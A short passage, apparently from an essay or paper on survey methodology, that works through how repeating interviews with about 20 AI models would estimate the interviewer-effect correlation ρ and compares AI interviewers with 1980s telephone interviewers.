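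Repeating the no-goal interviews with, say, 20 models would give an estimate of ρ, which a study with one interviewer can't provide. If the share of people choosing a nursing home varied between models with a standard deviation of five percentage points around 50%, after allowing for chance, ρ would be 0.05² / 0.25, or 0.01. AI interviewers would then differ from one another about as much as the telephone interviewers of the 1980s did, but each could be talking to millions of people.
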